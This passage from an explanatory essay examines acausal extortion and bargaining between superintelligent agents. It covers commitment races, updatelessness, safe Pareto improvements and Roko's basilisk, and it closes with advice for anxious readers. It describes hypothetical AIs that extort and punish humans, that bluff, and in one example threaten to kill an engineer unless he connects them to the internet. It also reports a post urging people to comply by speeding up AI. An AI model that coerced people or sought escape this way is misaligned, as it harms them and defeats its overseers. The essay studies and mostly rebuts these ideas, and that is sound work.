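So the rule works well only if the two sides make nearly compatible demands. The author expected superintelligences to make such demands because they would understand each other's biases. But understanding another agent's biases means modelling it, which the author had told them not to do until they had committed.

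In a note dated 13 April, the day after the post appeared, the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. On 16 April the author announced a "potentially fatal flaw" and withdrew the claim that resisting acausal influence is easy. The author kept the pie rule as a way to stop a small clash from becoming a disaster.

### Two ways the advice can fail

The doubt raised on 13 April was that an agent might imagine the other side accurately without meaning to. To decide what to demand, you have to think about which other agents might exist and what they might want. You could easily work out what a particular kind of agent would insist on, and you would then already know what it is committed to. You could resolve beforehand to ignore anything you learn this way, but only if you thought of it in time.

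How easily this could happen depends on how well the agents can predict each other. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) considers this ability in agents that influence one another without communication or other causal contact. A comment on related experiments, apparently by the same researcher, warns against confusing the ability to predict others with a willingness to cooperate. If a language model simply expects other models to reason as it does, and cooperates with them, they may take advantage of it. The comment mentions some evidence that GPT-5 was vulnerable in this way. A poor predictor is unlikely to see another agent's commitment by accident, but is also unlikely to guess a compatible demand.

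The more serious flaw, announced on 16 April, concerns an exception that a target committed to refusing all threats would be tempted to make. Suppose a threatener fixed its policy before it could have known anything about how she would respond. Her refusal did nothing to discourage this threatener, so refusing only means that she loses 500 instead of 100.

The exception saves her 400 whenever she meets such a threatener, but if many agents made it, it would restart the race to commit early. It doesn't apply to agents that committed in the hope of benefiting from it, which seems to keep it from encouraging threats. But a threatener would then do best if it committed without knowing that this would help. An agent with only a vague hunch that early commitments help would have a reason to act on the hunch before looking into it any further.

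In the comments, another participant argued that refusing can still be worthwhile. When an agent turns itself into something that can't negotiate, refusing its demand punishes the decision to become that way. If most such agents were made by people hoping to get an unfair deal, everyone will become suspicious of them, and hiding how they were made won't help. The author thought this might be right, but only if the target's refusal can influence minds much simpler than hers, which can't simulate her. The author suggested that the target's decision might be made up of simpler pieces of reasoning that those minds could imagine. This is possible, but nobody in the discussion showed that it was true.

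Refusing threats is a much more modest commitment than demanding 51% of a pie. Two agents that both demand 51% will always clash, while two that refuse all threats and make none will clash only if they disagree about what counts as a threat. So if the target wants to commit before modelling the other agent, it is safer for her to commit to refusing threats and leave her other demands open. She will still lose an extra 400 whenever she meets a threatener that would have punished her whatever her policy was.

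She could be even more cautious and commit only to the order in which she learns things. She would study bargaining in general first, and think about particular opponents only after settling on a strategy she trusted.

### Keeping to a policy whatever one learns

An updateless agent seems to have no need to avoid information about its opponent, because it will keep to the policy that looked best before it learned anything. In Chicken, an updateless Alice can watch Bob dare and still refuse to swerve. If Bob can predict that she won't swerve, he won't dare.

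But the policy that looked best depends on the agent's prior, the probabilities it started with. Suppose Alice and Bob are both updateless and have to choose without responding to each other. With the payoffs above, daring looks better to each of them if they think the other is less than about 5% likely to dare. If each starts at 3%, both dare and they crash. Each would learn of the mistake in time to swerve, but an updateless agent doesn't use what it learns in this way.

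Updatelessness therefore moves the problem into the prior, since nothing guarantees that two agents will start with priors that lead to compatible policies. The less an agent learns before fixing its policy, the more likely it is to be stuck with a bad guess, but if it gathers more evidence first, others can influence it through what it learns.

A prior can also omit a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin study this in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), using a version of Chicken where Bob is a perfect predictor who moves first. If Alice's policy is always to dare, a normal predictor swerves and she loses nothing. But a "crazy" predictor dares whatever her policy is. If the chance that Bob is crazy is *c*, always daring loses her 10*c* on average. Swerving whenever he dares loses her 1, because a normal predictor will then dare as well. So she should always dare if *c* is below one in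 ten, and otherwise swerve when he dares.

Now suppose Alice has never considered that Bob might be crazy. She plans always to dare, and is astonished when he dares too. If she is what Macé and colleagues call closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor before the game began. If that probability is one in two, her old plan would have lost her 5 on average, so she switches to the better policy and swerves.

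If Alice updated in the ordinary way instead, she would conclude that Bob must be crazy, because a normal predictor would never have dared against her original plan. She would then swerve, however rare crazy predictors are. An open-minded Alice who decides that she should have put the chance of a crazy predictor at one in twenty keeps daring, because always daring would still have been the best policy at the start.

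Open-mindedness can also be exploited. If a normal predictor knows that Alice would swerve at the thought of a crazy predictor, the normal predictor can dare so that she thinks of one. She then loses 1 to someone who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can both always avoid this exploitation and always be the best according to the agent's improved prior. They prefer the version that can sometimes be exploited, because the alternative requires Alice to crash into predictors who really are crazy. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) also supports the open-minded approach.

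This seems to be an improvement, since an agent that committed too early can correct mistakes it made because it hadn't thought of something. But it doesn't help two agents that have thought of everything and still disagree about how likely the other is to back down. An open-minded agent may also want to become closed-minded if other agents would find a fixed policy easier to predict, which brings back some of the pressure to commit early.

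Intelligent agents won't necessarily avoid all this by adopting the same decision theory and so making the same fair demand. Agents that make useful commitments do tend to do better, but it doesn't follow that followers of CDT will gradually turn into followers of something like FDT. A target who follows CDT will gladly bind herself to refuse if the threatener can see her do it, because this causes the threatener to leave her alone. She has no such reason if the threatener made its prediction before she had a chance to bind herself. The benefit comes from committing where other agents can see and respond to it, which she can do without reasoning acausally. Even two agents that do reason acausally can have different ideas of fairness, so neither can assume that the other will be moderate just because it is moderate itself.

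### Time to take it back

Another approach gives agents time to change their minds. Under a proposed protocol called Boomerang, everyone registers their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body. A new commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period, during which its maker can withdraw it.

Suppose the period is one minute. Alice registers "I dare" one second into a game of Chicken, and Bob registers the same thing a second later, before he has seen her message. They would crash without the protocol, but under it each sends the system a sealed decision about whether to withdraw. Only Bob's decision may depend on the other's, because Alice's commitment becomes final first. He decides to withdraw if she doesn't. She doesn't withdraw, so he swerves.

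The decisions have to stay secret until the period ends. Otherwise Alice could prove early that she wasn't going to withdraw, and there would be a new race to prove it first. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision too early cancel the commitment it belongs to.

Another rule lets the agent with the earlier commitment make its decision depend on a later offer. In the protocol's example, Bob would lose 20 by swerving, and Alice would gain 10. He offers to declare her the braver driver and pay her 1 if they both stop. She ends up with 11, and he loses only 1.

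Boomerang still rewards whoever registers first, and Bob could still refuse to back down in the hope of frightening Alice. But it limits the race to the very beginning and gives both sides time to notice a clash. Getting everyone to use it is hard, since an agent can gain by making a binding commitment somewhere else. It also doesn't help a target and a threatener who live centuries apart, because they have no shared system on which to register anything.

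### Making a clash less harmful

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, explains why it may not work for each agent to promise to drop its demand if it clashes with the other's. Suppose two AIs each program a successor to demand 60% of some resource, and neither can check what the other has done until later. If one is known to back down after a clash, the other has a reason to demand more. Each may therefore prefer a demand it can't withdraw.

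The agenda comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group working to prevent conflict between AI systems. It focuses on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. The agents don't have to agree on what is fair. They make the same demands as before, but arrange for a clash to do less damage. Surrogate goals are one example. Another is for two sides to agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate a war and accept the result instead of fighting a real one.

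In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents are negotiating over the values of an AI that will succeed them. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could add a clause that takes effect only if the other has a matching one. Under these clauses, they would still make the same demands, but if they failed to agree, each would try to seize control without using a doomsday device. Both prefer that fight to the device being set off.

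An agent might refuse to add such a clause because it fears that the other side will demand more once a clash is less dangerous, much as an insured driver may take more risks. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies how much such improvements can reduce the losses from failing to coordinate. It gives conditions under which each agent would choose to take part and neither would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. If both demand 60%, each would then get at least 40%, compared with 20% under the pie rule.

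With that guarantee, the gambler who demands 70% becomes a problem again. If an agent can count on 40% after a clash, it risks nothing by demanding 60% instead of 40%. An agent should therefore offer the softer outcome only if the other side hasn't raised its demand because of the offer. DiGiovanni acknowledges that one of the procedures in the 2025 paper makes the offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation, and plans to revise it. The results also assume that agents choose their commitments independently and that each can check precisely what the other would have done in different circumstances. Agents that can't communicate could check this only by modelling each other in great detail.

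DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without prompting, but worries that early AIs, or the people in charge of them, will make crude commitments that rule these improvements out. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments, and has found that most of these models reason poorly about the subject.

The order of commitments may matter too. An agent that adopts a surrogate goal before it settles its demands will care about the threats those demands could lead to, so it has no reason to inflate its demands. If it settles its demands first, expecting a surrogate goal to make any later threats harmless to it, it might ask for too much.

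## Can a person's thoughts give a future agent this incentive?

A person can give a future agent a reason to punish her only if her forecast depends on what the agent would really do and she acts on that forecast. The agent must also learn this, or think it likely enough, because otherwise it has no reason to treat her differently from someone who never thought about the agent. Alice could base her forecast on Bob's program, but someone who imagines a superintelligence after reading about the idea has no program to examine.

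### Yudkowsky's argument of 2014

In his 2010 comment, Yudkowsky told people not to think about such agents in detail. In a 2014 Reddit discussion, which LessWrong reproduces, he explained why he thought nobody could think about them in enough detail anyway.

He began with the obvious objection that punishing people can't change what they have already done. He didn't want to rely on this, because it assumes CDT. He argued that if we analyse blackmail in the same way as the prisoner's dilemma, most theories that let the players cooperate, including his own, also cast doubt on the objection.

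He also said that, under his theory, two players who both want to cooperate can do so only if they know certain things about each other. He thought that "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, knew enough to set themselves up for blackmail by a future AI, even if they tried.

Yudkowsky also argued that the AI would rather bluff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does best by defecting against someone who cooperates because they expect cooperation in return. That person would need to know the player very well to rule this out. For the AI, defecting means letting people believe in the punishment and then not spending any resources on it. Yudkowsky allowed that two AIs might know each other well enough to overcome this problem if both badly wanted to cooperate. But he asked why humans would make that effort, even if they could, when it would only give a blackmailer a reason to carry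 out its threat.

He mentioned further obstacles that he wouldn't describe, in case his reasoning had a flaw that someone could exploit. Nobody else can assess those, so readers can judge his argument only by the points about knowledge and bluffing.

### Why bluffing costs nothing

If a bluffer's target refuses and nothing happens to her, other people learn that his threats are empty. The future agent doesn't take this risk with people who lived before it, because nothing it does can change the choices they have already made. It doesn't even have to make the bluff, since those people imagined the threat and feared it before the agent existed.

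Suppose 1,000 people imagine the threatener in the running example, and 60% of them are frightened enough to pay. If they can't tell a threatener that punishes from one that only seems likely to, 600 of them pay either way, and the threatener collects 60,000. Punishing the other 400 would cost it 4,000 and gain it nothing.

Punishing is worthwhile only if some people can tell whether the threatener would really punish them, though they don't have to be very good at it. Suppose each person judges whether it would punish her, and pays if she thinks it would. If these judgments are right 53% of the time, a policy of punishing gains the threatener 1.3 per person on average. If they are right 50% of the time, the policy loses it 5 per person. If the threatener lost only 0.01 by harming someone, instead of 10, an accuracy of just over 50.0025% would be enough.

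So knowledge could be dangerous without being near-perfect. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that people's guesses about a superintelligence have practically no connection with what it would do. One LessWrong user recalled Nate Soares answering "Flatly: yes" when somebody asked whether a superintelligence could really push the probability below something like one in 10²⁴.

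A figure like that would be hard to defend, but there is good reason to think the connection is missing. Someone who wonders what a superintelligence would do usually starts from general ideas, such as that it would be powerful, that it would want to exist and that threats can be useful. These could all be equally true whether the AI bluffs or punishes, so she would have reached the same conclusion whichever kind the real AI turned out to be.

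To do better, she would have to study something that differs between the two, such as how a particular system decides whether to follow through when a target can't check. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), a guide for anxious readers, the LessWrong moderator Raemon argues that a human who vaguely imagines a future AI isn't doing this. Raemon would want a brain at least the size of a planet before trying to simulate an AI in enough detail to make a specific deal with it.

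This protection might not last. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that AIs probably can't extort humans in this way, but worried about what would happen once AIs exist, since they might be able to model one another much better.

### What the agent would find out

Even if a person's forecast did track the agent's policy, the agent would need evidence of this. One participant in a LessWrong discussion suggested that the agent would look for signs of mathematical work, or of careful thought about a specific AI design. If it found only general philosophical worries, it would know that the person couldn't tell a real threat from a bluff, so it could save its resources by not carrying out the threat.

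### Acting on the fear

The person also has to do something the agent wants that she wouldn't otherwise have done.

One LessWrong user concluded that there is no objective answer to whether acausal extortion works, because it depends on whether people choose to act on their thoughts about it. In the user's view, only people who act on those thoughts create the incentive. The user recommended not acting on them.

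This is partly right. If nobody would ever give in, a policy of punishing would only waste resources. But giving in doesn't create the incentive by itself, since a frightened target may give in regardless of the agent's policy. Someone who has already acted out of fear of a future AI hasn't given it a reason to hurt her by doing so.

The person who started the discussion asked whether people always have the option of refusing. Nobody can be certain that they would refuse, but certainty isn't necessary. Suppose a target would give in 5% of the time to a threatener that punishes, and never to one that doesn't. With the payoffs in the running example, the threatener would still lose 4.5 on average by adopting a policy of punishing her. If it lost much less by punishing, a 5% chance of her giving in could be enough to make the policy worthwhile, and she would have to rely on her forecast not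 depending on its policy.

Another participant thought acausal extortion fails mainly because so few people devote time and resources to it, and admitted that this wouldn't protect someone determined to make herself a target. That is true, but even a determined person would lack the knowledge she needed to become one.

### Prediction, credibility and signalling

*Factors of extortion scenarios* lists conditions that make extortion easier. Extortion works best if the threatener has much to gain and little to lose, if giving in is far less bad for the target than the threatened harm, and if that harm would hurt the target much more than it would hurt the threatener. An imagined superintelligence could meet all these conditions, so we can't conclude from the payoffs alone that its threat would fail.

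Mutual prediction is a bigger problem for the idea that a person's thoughts can give a future agent a reason to carry out its threat. A superintelligence could probably predict a person much better than she could predict it. If the worse predictor has the advantage, as in the argument the essay describes, this difference may help her.

The essay gives the example of an AI that wants an engineer to connect it to the internet. It threatens that if he refuses, it will kill him after it has taken over the world. The AI can talk to the engineer, and he knows exactly what it wants. Even so, according to the essay, the AI probably couldn't make the threat credible, because after taking over it would no longer have a reason to kill him. Someone imagining an AI that doesn't exist yet has much less information than the engineer does.

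Signalling to other agents could give the AI a reason to punish people that doesn't depend on what those people predicted. Agents who saw it carry out a threat might fear it more, or be less willing to cooperate with it. According to the essay, the overall effect would probably be bad for the threatener in most cases. If the effect were good, the AI would be punishing people to impress its contemporaries, much as Selten's chain store might fight one competitor to deter the next. Punishing people who had never thought about the AI would work just as well.

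The target also sends a signal if she gives in. Other agents then have more reason to threaten her, so she may lose more by complying than was originally demanded.

### Agents that want opposite things

If a threatener sends no message, the target has to guess what it wants. She may then think of other possible agents that want the opposite.

Suppose a person is considering whether to help bring about a future AI, A, and helping would leave her worse off by 100. A might impose a harm of 500 on people who didn't help it. A rival, B, might impose the same harm on people who helped A.

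| Chance that A punishes her for not helping | Chance that B punishes her for helping A | Average loss if she helps A | Average loss if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 150 | 50 |
| 25% | 10% | 150 | 125 |
| 35% | 10% | 150 | 175 |

In the first row, she faces the same 10% chance of harm whatever she does, so she should save the 100. Helping A is better for her only if A's threat is more than 20 percentage points more likely to be real than B's.

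If the harm is very large, the threats cancel out only if they are almost equally likely. With a harm of 500,000, a difference of 0.02 percentage points would be enough to make helping A worthwhile. Defenders of Roko's argument say that there is such a difference. Almost any AI would want to exist, they argue, so an AI that rewards help should be more likely than one that punishes it. They add that Roko's version is the best known, which might make it a natural one for both people and AIs to settle on.

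One LessWrong user replied that making one AI more likely makes others less likely. If the possible AIs are nearly identical, a person can only slightly affect which of them exists, so none has much reason to threaten her. If they are very different, their demands will conflict. The other side answered that an AI might care about even a tiny change in its chance of controlling the future. But rival AIs would care about that change too.

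The demands may not cancel exactly, but these considerations make it very hard for a person to know which ones outweigh the others, and acting on a wrong guess could increase her danger.

Opposed threats need not leave her worse off, even though she will defy one of the agents whatever she does. An agent gains by punishing her only if its policy changes her behaviour. If the threats pull her equally in opposite directions, neither A nor B can influence her, and each would waste resources by punishing her. *Factors of extortion scenarios* makes a related point about "threat auctions", in which several extortionists try to outbid each other with larger threats. The target can't satisfy them all, so a policy of never giving in becomes more attractive.

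### Pascal's mugging

People often compare Roko's argument to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but the stranger can always name a larger number. If your doubts don't grow as quickly as the number does, your expected loss from refusing will eventually exceed five dollars. If you accept this reasoning, anyone who can name a large enough number can take all your money.

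Roko's argument also depends on multiplying a small probability by a very great harm. So does Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to cause a vast harm unless you pay him. As with A and B, one reply is that the mugger might just as easily punish you for paying.

The two cases differ in how plausible the threatener is. We have no reason to believe in the mugger's magic powers, but many people expect somebody to build a superintelligence, perhaps within decades. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, posted on LessWrong on 26 April 2026, therefore argues that we can't dismiss the AI's threat as we dismiss the mugger's. This is a fair point about whether the AI will exist, but we would still need to know how likely it is to punish a particular person, and whether anything she does now would change that likelihood.

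In other ways the mugger's threat is more convincing. He is standing in front of you, you know what he wants, and he will see whether you pay.

### The case that the threat might work

The same post is the fullest recent defence of taking Roko's argument seriously. Its author had asked LessWrong users for counterarguments and found the answers inconclusive. According to the author, the users agree that such threats don't work on humans but disagree about why.

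That is a reasonable complaint about the quality of the debate, but it doesn't leave the question completely unsettled. Several considerations can each make a threat less likely to work, even if none rules it out.

The post's best argument is that a person may not need a detailed model of a superintelligence, because most of its thinking has nothing to do with whether it will punish her. If the reasoning behind that decision is as simple as Roko's argument, she can follow all of it, and her thoughts may match the relevant part of the AI's.

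But she also has to know whether the AI acts on that reasoning. The post considers an AI that works through the argument as a human would and then discards the result. It replies that if the AI can logically do this, the human was wrong to think the argument sound. That seems correct, and she can't rule out such an AI, because an AI can understand Roko's argument and still be bluffing.

The author also suggests that the AI could save resources by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen share of cases. This would also weaken the threat. If the threatener in the running example punished one refusal in ten, its average cost would fall from 10 to 1. But a target who knew this would expect to lose only 50 by refusing, so she wouldn't pay 100. The threatener would need to make the harm much greater to compensate.

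People also disagree about whether the AI would reason acausally at all. The LessWrong user Tailcalled argues that an AI that began with CDT might rewrite itself to take account of other agents' predictions, but only for dealings that start after the change. It would have no reason to care about predictions people had already made. The author replies that an AI might still find it useful to influence how many possible worlds contain it. An AI that already reasoned acausally might agree, but this doesn't explain why one that follows CDT would start reasoning that way.

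*Worrying less about acausal extortion* describes Andrew Critch's more hopeful view that civilizations able to reason about each other at a distance would form something like a society, with shared norms, instead of making isolated deals. The dissenting author finds this comforting, but fears that superintelligences might leave humans out of their agreements, as humans leave out animals. That is possible, but if humans understand too little to take part in such agreements, they may also understand too little for these threats to work on them.

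The post ends by arguing that someone who has already thought deeply about the threat, and can't rule it out, should comply by helping to speed up AI. It gives a 0.1% chance as an example of a risk too great to ignore, on the grounds that nothing matters more than avoiding a sufficiently painful torture. A commenter objected that extreme suffering has to be likely enough as well as bad enough. The person's decision should also depend on how much complying would reduce her chance of being harmed, after allowing for any agents that would punish her for it, rather than on the 0.1%. The commenter also pointed out that a hostile AI might hurt people for reasons unrelated to their predictions. Helping to build it sooner would not protect them from that.

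The commenter thought it would be more useful to write a simple program that reasons its way into giving in to an acausal threat, and then check whether each step is justified. People could ask exactly why the program concludes that the threatener exists and why that should affect its decision. The author later withdrew their replies in the comments but left the post up.

### Advice for people who are worried

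Raemon wrote *Worrying less about acausal extortion* because about once a month a new user came to LessWrong frightened by Roko's argument or a similar one. Other users would explain why there was no need to worry, and the new user would ask about a special case the explanation hadn't covered. Raemon came to think that many of these people were stuck in a loop of anxiety that more explanation prolonged.

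The guide's short answer is that they shouldn't worry. Raemon is confident that these threats don't work on humans. If there were an exception, thinking about it would presumably do more harm than good. Either way, a frightened person has nothing to gain by studying the subject further.

This advice fits what the threatener would need to have an incentive to carry out the threat. A person who means to refuse anyway can't make herself safer by modelling the threatener more accurately. She also doesn't have to worry that she has already thought too much, because imagining an AI in general terms doesn't make her forecast depend on what a real one would do.

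Raemon suggests that a worried person find something else interesting to think about and look after their sleep, exercise, food and friendships. If exercise is hard, they could start with a ten-minute walk. They could also ask a friend to take the problem seriously for one or two conversations, preferably in person or by video. Therapy may help, and a commenter adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade. If the thoughts are persistent and intrusive, Raemon recommends asking a psychiatrist about anxiety or depression, and guesses that this is relevant in more than 30% of cases that last over a month.

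The guide acknowledges that these are first guesses, because Raemon hadn't seen anyone go from very worried to not worried. One commenter, who had been anxious for about ten months, found the passage on Critch's ideas made things a little scarier. Another objected that telling people to move on doesn't answer their argument. But Raemon knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously, weren't worried about extortion, and mostly got on with their daily lives.
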